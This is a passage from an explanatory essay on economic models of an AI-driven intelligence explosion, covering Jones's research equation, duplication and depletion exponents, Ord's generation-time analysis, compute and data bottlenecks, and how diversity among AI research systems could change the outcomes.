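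The paper presents the threshold as a hypothesis and gives no way to measure how close a model is to it. Its conclusion that current language models fall short is based on a review of experiments, not on the theorems. The impossibility result does not prevent a pool from testing one particular change at a time, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A research system can also read its training code and measure its successors without any one model understanding itself completely. The threshold would matter less for a pool whose members can examine one another than for a single model working alone.

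## How diversity enters the equations of an intelligence explosion

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. The equation has no term for diversity, but one of its exponents measures how much productivity researchers lose by working at the same time, and a pool of similar AI systems could easily lose more than a varied one.

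### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their basic productivity.

The duplication exponent, λ, sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling them makes progress only 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8), and if λ is 0.5, only 1.41 times. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". It occurs partly because people do the same work and partly because larger groups are harder to coordinate.

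The depletion exponent, β, sets how quickly further improvements get harder. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), so with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology advances. Jones suggested that technology nevertheless grew exponentially because technological advances let the population grow, which supplied more researchers.

### When AI systems are the researchers

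AI software can supply more researchers much faster than population growth can. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets out the usual argument. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the amount of compute, the AI labor available is L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

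dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and slows down research by a factor of 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β.

The substitution assumes that AI does all the research. It also counts only additional copies, not smarter ones, so Ord calls the result a labor explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound. (The idea is older than the recent economic models. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec used it decades ago, in models where AI labor speeds up the improvement of computer chips.)

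Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a numerical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In the model, infinitely many such doublings fit into eight months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite.

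This example assumes that no system repeats another's work. If duplication lowers λ to 0.5, two systems together produce only 1.41 useful papers a month. The second doubling in the explosive case then takes 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and each later doubling takes about 6% longer than the one before. Duplication therefore makes the growth rate fall instead of rise, even though ideas are no harder to find.

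The same thing happens in the equation. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. In them, β is 0.6, so each doubling takes about 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of A (1 + λ − β) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 12 months |
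| Time for the first ten doublings | 35 months | 84 months |

With λ at 0.8, the doublings take at most 46 months in total, however many there are, whereas with λ at 0.5, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

### Different definitions of r

Papers on this subject often use a single number, r, for the threshold, but define it differently. Ord uses r for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Eth and Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles, which in Jones's terms is λ/β. Both versions equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold for accelerating growth, but their values usually differ away from it. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, r is 1.2 by Ord's definition and 1.33 by Eth and Davidson's.

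Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate r as λα/β, where α is the weight of thinking, as opposed to compute for experiments, in producing software progress. Their central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. Ord's exponent for the same model would be 1.05. With an exponent of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, compared with only 3% less at 1.05.

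### Estimates of the returns to software research

The ratio has the practical advantage that researchers can estimate it from history, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from computer vision, where Eth and Davidson report an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other fields differ widely:

- 0.8 for chess programs
- 1.1 for linear programming, a common type of optimization problem
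- 1.6 for reinforcement learning
- 3.5 for SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, for AI software as a whole, was about 1 to 4, which they lowered to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. Progress differs greatly across these values. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, although software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days.

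Davidson and Houlden start from the same figure for computer vision and adjust it:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
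| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as a median, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60%. Every adjustment in the table is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, and they acknowledge that several rest on guesswork. The data therefore don't settle whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

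An r of 1.2 also produces only modest acceleration, because Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches a ceiling. They place this ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that fully automates AI research. With their central values, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, and the fastest doubling is only about 14% shorter than the first. Most of the speed in this case comes from a one-time jump at the start, when automation makes software progress eight times as fast. Their full set of simulations gives about a 60% chance that three years of AI progress at recent rates happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years do.

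Growth models with more feedback loops can produce explosive growth more easily. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two such loops, in which research in one sector helps research in others and a richer economy funds more research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years.

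### Do copies duplicate more work than people do?

The data behind these estimates come from human researchers. If AI copies have a different λ and nothing else changes, r changes in proportion. Starting from Davidson and Houlden's central values, the results would be:

| λ for AI copies | r |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 (same as people) | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 |

A fairly small increase in duplication prevents acceleration, and a fairly small decrease makes acceleration much stronger. These effects depend on how much AI copies duplicate work compared with people. If λ had always been below 0.6 for people too, the historical data would also imply a lower β, and r would still be 1.2.

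Neither Forethought model adjusts for how similar the copies are. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 for AI systems and say they know of no good evidence about its value. Eth and Davidson leave duplication out of their projections, but expect it to affect AI systems less than people, because developers can copy a system exactly and the copies can share databases.

Better coordination is the main reason to expect a higher λ. Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new copies can start with the same weights and context, so they need no years of training to understand one another's work. They can also share code and experiment logs. A small change in instructions can improve coordination too. In the map game, nearly all of the sixteen copies opened in the center until they received a one-sentence instruction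 to start at random.

But Trammell thinks today's AI systems are much less diverse than human teams, and calls this a severe limitation. Even if every copy were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI systems to become more diverse eventually, because developers can alter neural networks far more than anyone can alter a brain.

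Both effects could be real at different stages of research. A shared log stops two copies from running the same experiment, which helps most when there are many promising experiments to run. But it can't supply an idea that none of the copies has. A pool of copies might therefore have a high λ at first and a much lower one once the obvious ideas have been tried.

Similarity should do less harm when developers use better software to run each copy faster instead of running more copies. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their model, the extra speed multiplies the pace of progress by 5.5 and the extra copies multiply it by only 2.8, for a total of about 15. Cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the total to about 9, entirely because the extra copies contribute less.

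Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period and finding the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work. Running the test once with copies of one model and once with a mixture of equally capable models would show how much similarity lowers λ.

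### Why no value of λ describes a shared blind spot

As long as λ is above zero, enough extra researchers can speed up progress by any amount. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. A shared blind spot limits what extra copies can add. In the five-family example, the best family's chance of success could never exceed 0.70, and the λ that fits its results drops from 0.93 between one and two attempts to 0.10 between 25 and 50. Anyone who measured λ with a few copies and assumed it was constant would badly overestimate what a million copies could do.

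Trammell has a related objection to the standard models. Adding engineers to a robot factory, however many, won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that useful research depends on the scarcer of two inputs, research effort and the "parallelization technology" that lets people or AI systems divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example of this technology. The standard results hold if the technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower or doesn't happen.

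An invented version shows how this changes the equation. Suppose the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^φ, while the number that the computers can run grows as A. When usefulness is the tighter limit, the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1 + λφ − β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6:

| Growth of the useful number | Exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as A | 1.2 | Acceleration, as before |
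| As A^0.9 | 1.12 | Slower acceleration |
| As A^0.75 | 1.0 | Steady exponential growth |
| None | 0.4 | Growth that keeps slowing down |

An r below 1 in the historical data would still rule out an explosion on fixed compute, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one, because the data contain little evidence about how well millions of AI researchers could work in parallel.

Even the bottom row is too optimistic for a pool with a blind spot. Progress there slows but never ends, whereas a pool that has found everything its members are able to find stops completely. Changing β doesn't help either. As Ord notes, diminishing returns in the standard models can slow progress but can't halt it, and this is only a by-product of using a power of A. More flexible equations do have plateaus. If f(A) is the usual growth term, for instance, then

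dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

comes to rest where f(A) reaches K. Ord lists several possible causes of such a plateau, including the physical limits of computing, the limits of neural networks, and shortcomings of the AI that starts the process. A shared blind spot belongs with the last of these.

Davidson and Houlden's model includes a ceiling, so it can give a rough estimate of the effect of a shared blind spot. If the blind spot halved the distance to the ceiling and their other central values stayed the same, acceleration would end after about four doublings instead of seven. Unlike a physical limit, this ceiling can rise again if someone adds an AI system that doesn't share the blind spot.

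### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

When the exponent of A is above 1, the equation has a singularity, meaning A goes to infinity at a definite date. Few if any modelers expect this to happen literally. They expect something outside the model to intervene first, though the equation may still describe a long stretch of progress before then. Ord finds that much of the singularity comes from the form of the equation.

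His first step is to replace the power of A with any function, so that dA/dt = f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. A singularity requires more, namely that this integral is finite:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level of A to infinity

The integral adds up the time that each small gain takes. If f(A) = A², the sum is finite, so A reaches infinity in finite time. If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate keeps rising, but the sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. It grows as an exponential of an exponential instead. This could happen if each AI researcher became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. But few functions make the growth rate keep rising without A reaching infinity in finite time, and Ord thinks duplication or depletion could easily push growth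 out of this range.

The gap becomes much wider once the model includes the time that improvement takes. The equations so far assume that every tiny gain starts producing further gains immediately. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. Ord therefore counts rounds:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose A starts at 2 and f(A) = A². In the continuous model, with time in years, A becomes infinite after six months. If each round takes a year, A is 6 after one year, then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite. It stays finite for any f, because there are only finitely many rounds in any finite time and each adds a finite amount.

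Generation time is the time one full round takes. If T(n) is the generation time of round n, Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

Solomonoff's model from 1985 meets both conditions. If AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. The first condition is very hard to meet in reality because generation time has to approach zero quickly. If it shrinks only as 1/n, no singularity occurs even if A is multiplied by 2^A in every round. If it shrinks as 1/n^1.01, adding just 1/n to A in each round is enough to produce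 one.

Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly reach a floor. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting the tools around a fixed model, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would probably run out of gains quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He considers the following sequence plausible:

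1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden require training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and this barely changes their results. They set no minimum training time, so this doesn't answer Ord's objection. The result does suggest that a minimum matters more for how an explosion ends than for its first year.

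It would be hard to tell during an explosion which kind of growth was under way. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising at that pace, A would still have no singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of f. He suggests that companies could report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. He warns that progress without a singularity could still be dangerous, since just running at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

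### What a slow search does to generation time

Ord's examples of generation time are mostly about building and training. But training can't start until someone finds an improvement worth training, so generation time also includes the time it takes to find one. The similarity of the systems in a pool enters his analysis through this search time, although he doesn't discuss it.

In an invented example, training the first successor takes 30 days, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A varied pool always needs 10 days to find a worthwhile new idea. A uniform pool also needs 10 days at first, but its search time doubles every round as its members run out of ideas.

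| Round | Training (days) | Generation time, varied pool (days) | Generation time, uniform pool (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 83.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 161.9 |

If every round doubles A, the varied pool eventually doubles A about every ten days. It never reaches a singularity because its search time doesn't shrink. The uniform pool speeds up once and then slows down, even though its training keeps getting faster. If the next idea lies in a shared blind spot, the search never ends and there is no next round. Adding copies shortens the search only if they look in different places.

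Variety can also lengthen a round. Keeping groups of agents apart before they compare results, as in the virus-remedy experiment, delays the moment when every system gets the best improvement. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much larger the improvement is. Ord relates the two through the doubling time:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(A after the round / A before it)

If a uniform pool finishes a round in 20 days and multiplies A by 1.4, its doubling time is 41 days. A varied pool that takes 30 days but multiplies A by 2 has a doubling time of 30 days, so it improves faster despite its slower rounds. If the varied pool's rounds took 45 days instead, the uniform pool would improve faster for as long as it kept finding improvements of the same size.

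## Limits that diversity does not remove

When a breakthrough makes one input to research abundant, progress starts to depend on another, such as compute, data or time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents that can improve only part of the training process can produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. In an invented version of the paper's example, training a model takes 100 units of compute, 60 for one process and 40 for another, and the agents can improve only the first. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total falls to 46 units. A second tenfold improvement lowers the total only to 40.6, because 40 of the 46 units were already going to the process they can't improve.

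A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. Code that already runs at 50% of the chips' maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

### When one input can't replace another

Economists often use a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) function to describe inputs that partly replace each other:

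Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of research, K is compute, L is research labor, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a developer that minimizes its costs will use σ% more labor per unit of compute. With compute fixed, adding labor can raise the pace of research to any level if σ is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

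With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. Ten times as much labor raises output to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. Unlimited labor removes the second term and raises output to 2.

Amdahl's law leads to the same result for computer programs. If half of a program's running time goes to a part that can't run any faster, speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the law combines the speeds of the parts as a weighted harmonic mean, which is the CES function with an elasticity of 0.5.

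Higher elasticities raise the ceiling a great deal. The table shows the pace of research with fixed compute and equal weights.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.31 | 3.76 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.77 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 2.96 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | No limit |

Elasticities of substitution of 0.83 and 1 give similar results when labor increases tenfold, so a small experiment could hardly distinguish them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises this problem with economists' estimates, which often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. A software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several factors of ten.

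The ceiling also depends on how scarce labor is at the start. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labor doubles output if labor has a weight of one half, but triples it if the weight is two thirds.

### Weak links in research

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to automation. They divided production, including the production of ideas, into tasks that can't easily replace one another. The tasks people still do then limit total production, however well machines do the rest. Growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task.

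The last tasks to be automated therefore matter most. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks with unlimited labor, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The same people now do only a tenth of the tasks, so they can do ten times as much of each. Those tasks also count for only a tenth of the average, which allows another factor of ten. Research can run at up to 100 times its original pace. The limit is 4 times the original pace with half of the tasks automated, and 10,000 times with 99% automated.

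Benjamin Jones's model also includes tasks that machines did before AI, and it lets laboratories move money toward whatever is slowing their research. In his main example, infinitely capable AI makes research 4 times as fast if it takes over a quarter of the human tasks and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%. He uses an elasticity of 0.5 partly because an earlier study he co-wrote found roughly that value for the median scientific or technological field. That study varied the people in a team, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

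Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate how weak links affect growth in the whole economy. In their simulations, if AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once AI has taken over the last weak links. An AI company could automate its own research much sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for farms or hospitals to be automated.

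But full automation may not be necessary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research in which people always do some of the tasks, but their share shrinks toward zero. In this model, progress can accelerate indefinitely if the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute both grow fast enough. Neither is enough alone. For example, if AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to cover more work.

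Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns must exceed 1, and they do in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. His model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for training and experiments.

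### Can researchers make up for fixed compute?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and research compute at four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes.

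Their first model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labor could replace compute fairly easily. Their second counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how much a company can save by predicting large results from small tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

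If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the same condition as in the standard models, that λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the model's very close fit is unsurprising. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the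 true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute, and it falls to 0.89 when they use a different method.

Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range of 0 to 0.83, but takes these figures from a model of the wider economy. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing evidence is weaker than most people realize. An experiment could randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and compute. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress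 with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Why large experiments matter

A method that works best in small tests may not work best at full size. In an invented example, method A's error falls by 21% with every tenfold increase in compute, and method B's falls by 29%.

| Compute per run | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
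| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

An agent that picks the winner of the three smaller tests will discard the better method. A more careful agent will notice that B is catching up and predict that it will overtake A. How much researchers need large experiments therefore depends on how well they can extrapolate, and more skilled AI researchers might extrapolate better. But extrapolation fails if a trend changes or a new ability appears only in large models.

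The 2025 note from Forethought gives several reasons to expect compute to matter less than the pessimistic estimates imply:

- When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow, so compute no longer sets a fixed ceiling.
- AI researchers can become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every employee to the level of the best would speed up progress sixfold.
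- Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

The first point doesn't count against Whitfill and Wu's second model. More efficient software also lets a company train a more capable frontier model, so a test near the new frontier uses as large a share of the company's computers as before. The third point is better evidence against that model, but the experiments of the past decade also grew in absolute size, and that growth would stop if compute were fixed.

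Forethought's note concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could halt the later ones. The note tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware.

Some improvements may need large models to work at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which estimates that algorithms for pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with this formula for capability:

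C = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

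Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this effect could very plausibly block an explosion. If progress were half as fast with constant training compute, the returns to software research, r, would also halve. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a reduction of about that size, which is one reason the estimate is so close to the threshold.

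### Will data run out first?

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the case that a shortage of data will slow self-improvement. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that AI research involves many skills people learn through experience, such as choosing promising questions, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computer clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has run, so learning more efficiently from existing data can't supply it.

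Companies could record experts at work. But Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and their first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already finds too few top experts to hire. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

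Forethought answers by separating three kinds of shortage, the first of which is quantity. Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate improvements that get the same capability from less compute and data, so they don't depend on ever more data. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Developers now improve their data by removing poor text and paying experts for good examples. Once the data matches the work of the best people, AI has to produce better examples itself. It can do so by thinking for longer, or by practicing on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find.

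The third shortage is coverage, or data on skills missing from the existing data. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, it will have no such material to learn from. A system that matches people at using old methods could therefore fall behind them at using its own inventions. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI can write its own practice material, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from generated text than from human writing.

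Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps make every step harder by a similar amount, so they slow an explosion without preventing acceleration. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each advance still comes faster than the last. But this may not hold if the handicap grows. If it adds nothing to the first advance, 50% to the second and 125% to the third, they take 12, 13.5 and about 15 months, and progress slows down.

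The handicap from the paradigm tax could plausibly hold steady or shrink, because better learning methods would reduce it. This is less certain for the handicap from quality, because wrong answers make up a larger share of what a checker accepts as problems get harder. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, but this is a judgment rather than a calculation.

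The two sides also disagree less about the period before an explosion. Forethought accepts that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, the subject of most of Reed's examples. It is confident mainly about what happens once AI can match human researchers. It argues that a company can then watch its AI researchers at work, see where they fail and build training tasks to correct those failures.

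### Experiments that have to wait

An agent that needs the result of one training run to design the next can't start both at once, and extra agents can't start the second one early either. If a project needs W days of experiments in total, p of them can run at once, and the longest chain of dependent experiments takes S days, the project's length T is at least:

T ≥ max(W/p, S)

For example, a project might need 1,000 one-day experiments, with 20 in the longest chain of experiments that depend on one another. Running ten at a time takes at least 100 days, and running 50 at a time takes at least 20. Even with enough capacity to run all 1,000 at once, the project would still take 20 days, because each experiment in that chain needs the result of the one before it.

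Faster thinking shortens only the time between experiments. If each round takes ten days of thinking and ten days of training, AI researchers who think 100 times as fast cut the round from 20 days to 10.1. Even faster thinking can't speed up the round by more than a factor of two, because the training still takes ten days (Amdahl's law).

Agents can avoid some waiting by preparing for every possible result. If each experiment either succeeds or fails, they can run three stages at once, but this takes seven experiments instead of three: one for the first stage, two for the second and four for the third. Ten stages would take 1,023 experiments instead of ten. Agents could easily write them all, but the compute required roughly doubles with each extra stage.

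Eth and Davidson reply, in an earlier report for Forethought, that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten training runs and experiments. The wait gets shorter only if developers use the gains to finish the same run sooner, rather than to train a better model in the same time. Delays will be much longer in fields where results depend on natural processes. According to Transformer, AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow aging. People on both sides of the data debate mostly accept that such delays will remain.

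### What a varied pool costs

When compute is fixed, each additional approach leaves less for the others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A company with that ratio could run about nine full-size experiments on one approach, but fewer than two per approach if it split the budget evenly among five.

The split does much less harm if small tests reliably predict full-size results. In the table of methods A and B, the three smaller tests take 1,110 units of compute in total, so a budget of 10,000 units could cover either one full-size run or small tests of nine methods. If methods need full-size tests, there is more reason to concentrate on one or two approaches.

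Separately trained models take the most compute because each needs its own pretraining run. Under method A, a base model trained with a fifth of a 10,000-unit budget would have an error of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for one trained with the full budget. Copies of one base model avoid this increase in error but share many blind spots.

Forethought's paradigm tax would rise with diversity too. If five groups of agents invent five replacements for the transformer, the pool needs practice material for all five. The groups could share general material, such as mathematics problems, but each design would need its own examples of how to use it. This is an inference from Forethought's argument, and nobody has measured the tax.

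Dividing computers among research lines can also slow each line. Suppose a cluster takes 20 days to run a series of 20 experiments, each depending on the last, using all its chips on each experiment. If ten research lines divide the chips equally and each experiment runs a tenth as fast, every line takes 200 days. The pool then produces results on ten approaches instead of one, but the first complete result takes ten times as long.

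### Ways around a scarce input

Diversity helps most when it changes which input is scarce. Suppose two families of AI systems can each do 90% of research tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks and unlimited AI labor. One family alone could make research up to 100 times as fast. If the families fail independently, together they can do 99% of the tasks, and the maximum speedup rises to 10,000 times. If half of the tasks that defeat one family also defeat the other, people must do 5% of the tasks, and the maximum is 400 times. If both families fail on exactly the same tasks, the maximum stays at 100 times.

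Weak-link models give a strong reason to want systems that fail in different ways, even when the second family is no better than the first. But the ceilings in these models assume as much AI labor as the pool can use, and adding a second family doesn't supply the computers to run it.

A pool held back by one task may also find another way to do it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, different procedures for the same task can replace one another, though different tasks can't easily do so. Farmers, for example, have tilled soil by hand, with oxen and with tractors, and they need only the best of these methods. An AI pool that lacks compute for large experiments could try to extrapolate from smaller ones, design more informative tests, or improve the tools around an existing model. Forethought's 2025 note calls this a "strongest link" situation, because only one of the routes has to work.

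If there are five such routes and each has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 83%. If all five depend on the same kind of large experiment, that chance may be no better than 30%. Forethought doesn't estimate these chances or how closely the routes are related. It reasonably argues that such routes exist, since researchers already use all of them to some degree, but how far any of them could go without more compute is conjecture.

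Data is another limit. Forethought suggests that if deep learning can't learn efficiently enough from data, companies could run a massive parallel search for a new approach. Reed expects even very good automated researchers to be weak at finding new paradigms. Separately trained models might find paradigms that copies of one model would miss, but none of these works tests that.

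## What AI systems doing research show so far

Researchers have measured how alike language models are by comparing what they write and by comparing what they get wrong. Both methods show a lot of similarity, even between models from rival companies.

### How alike are today's models?

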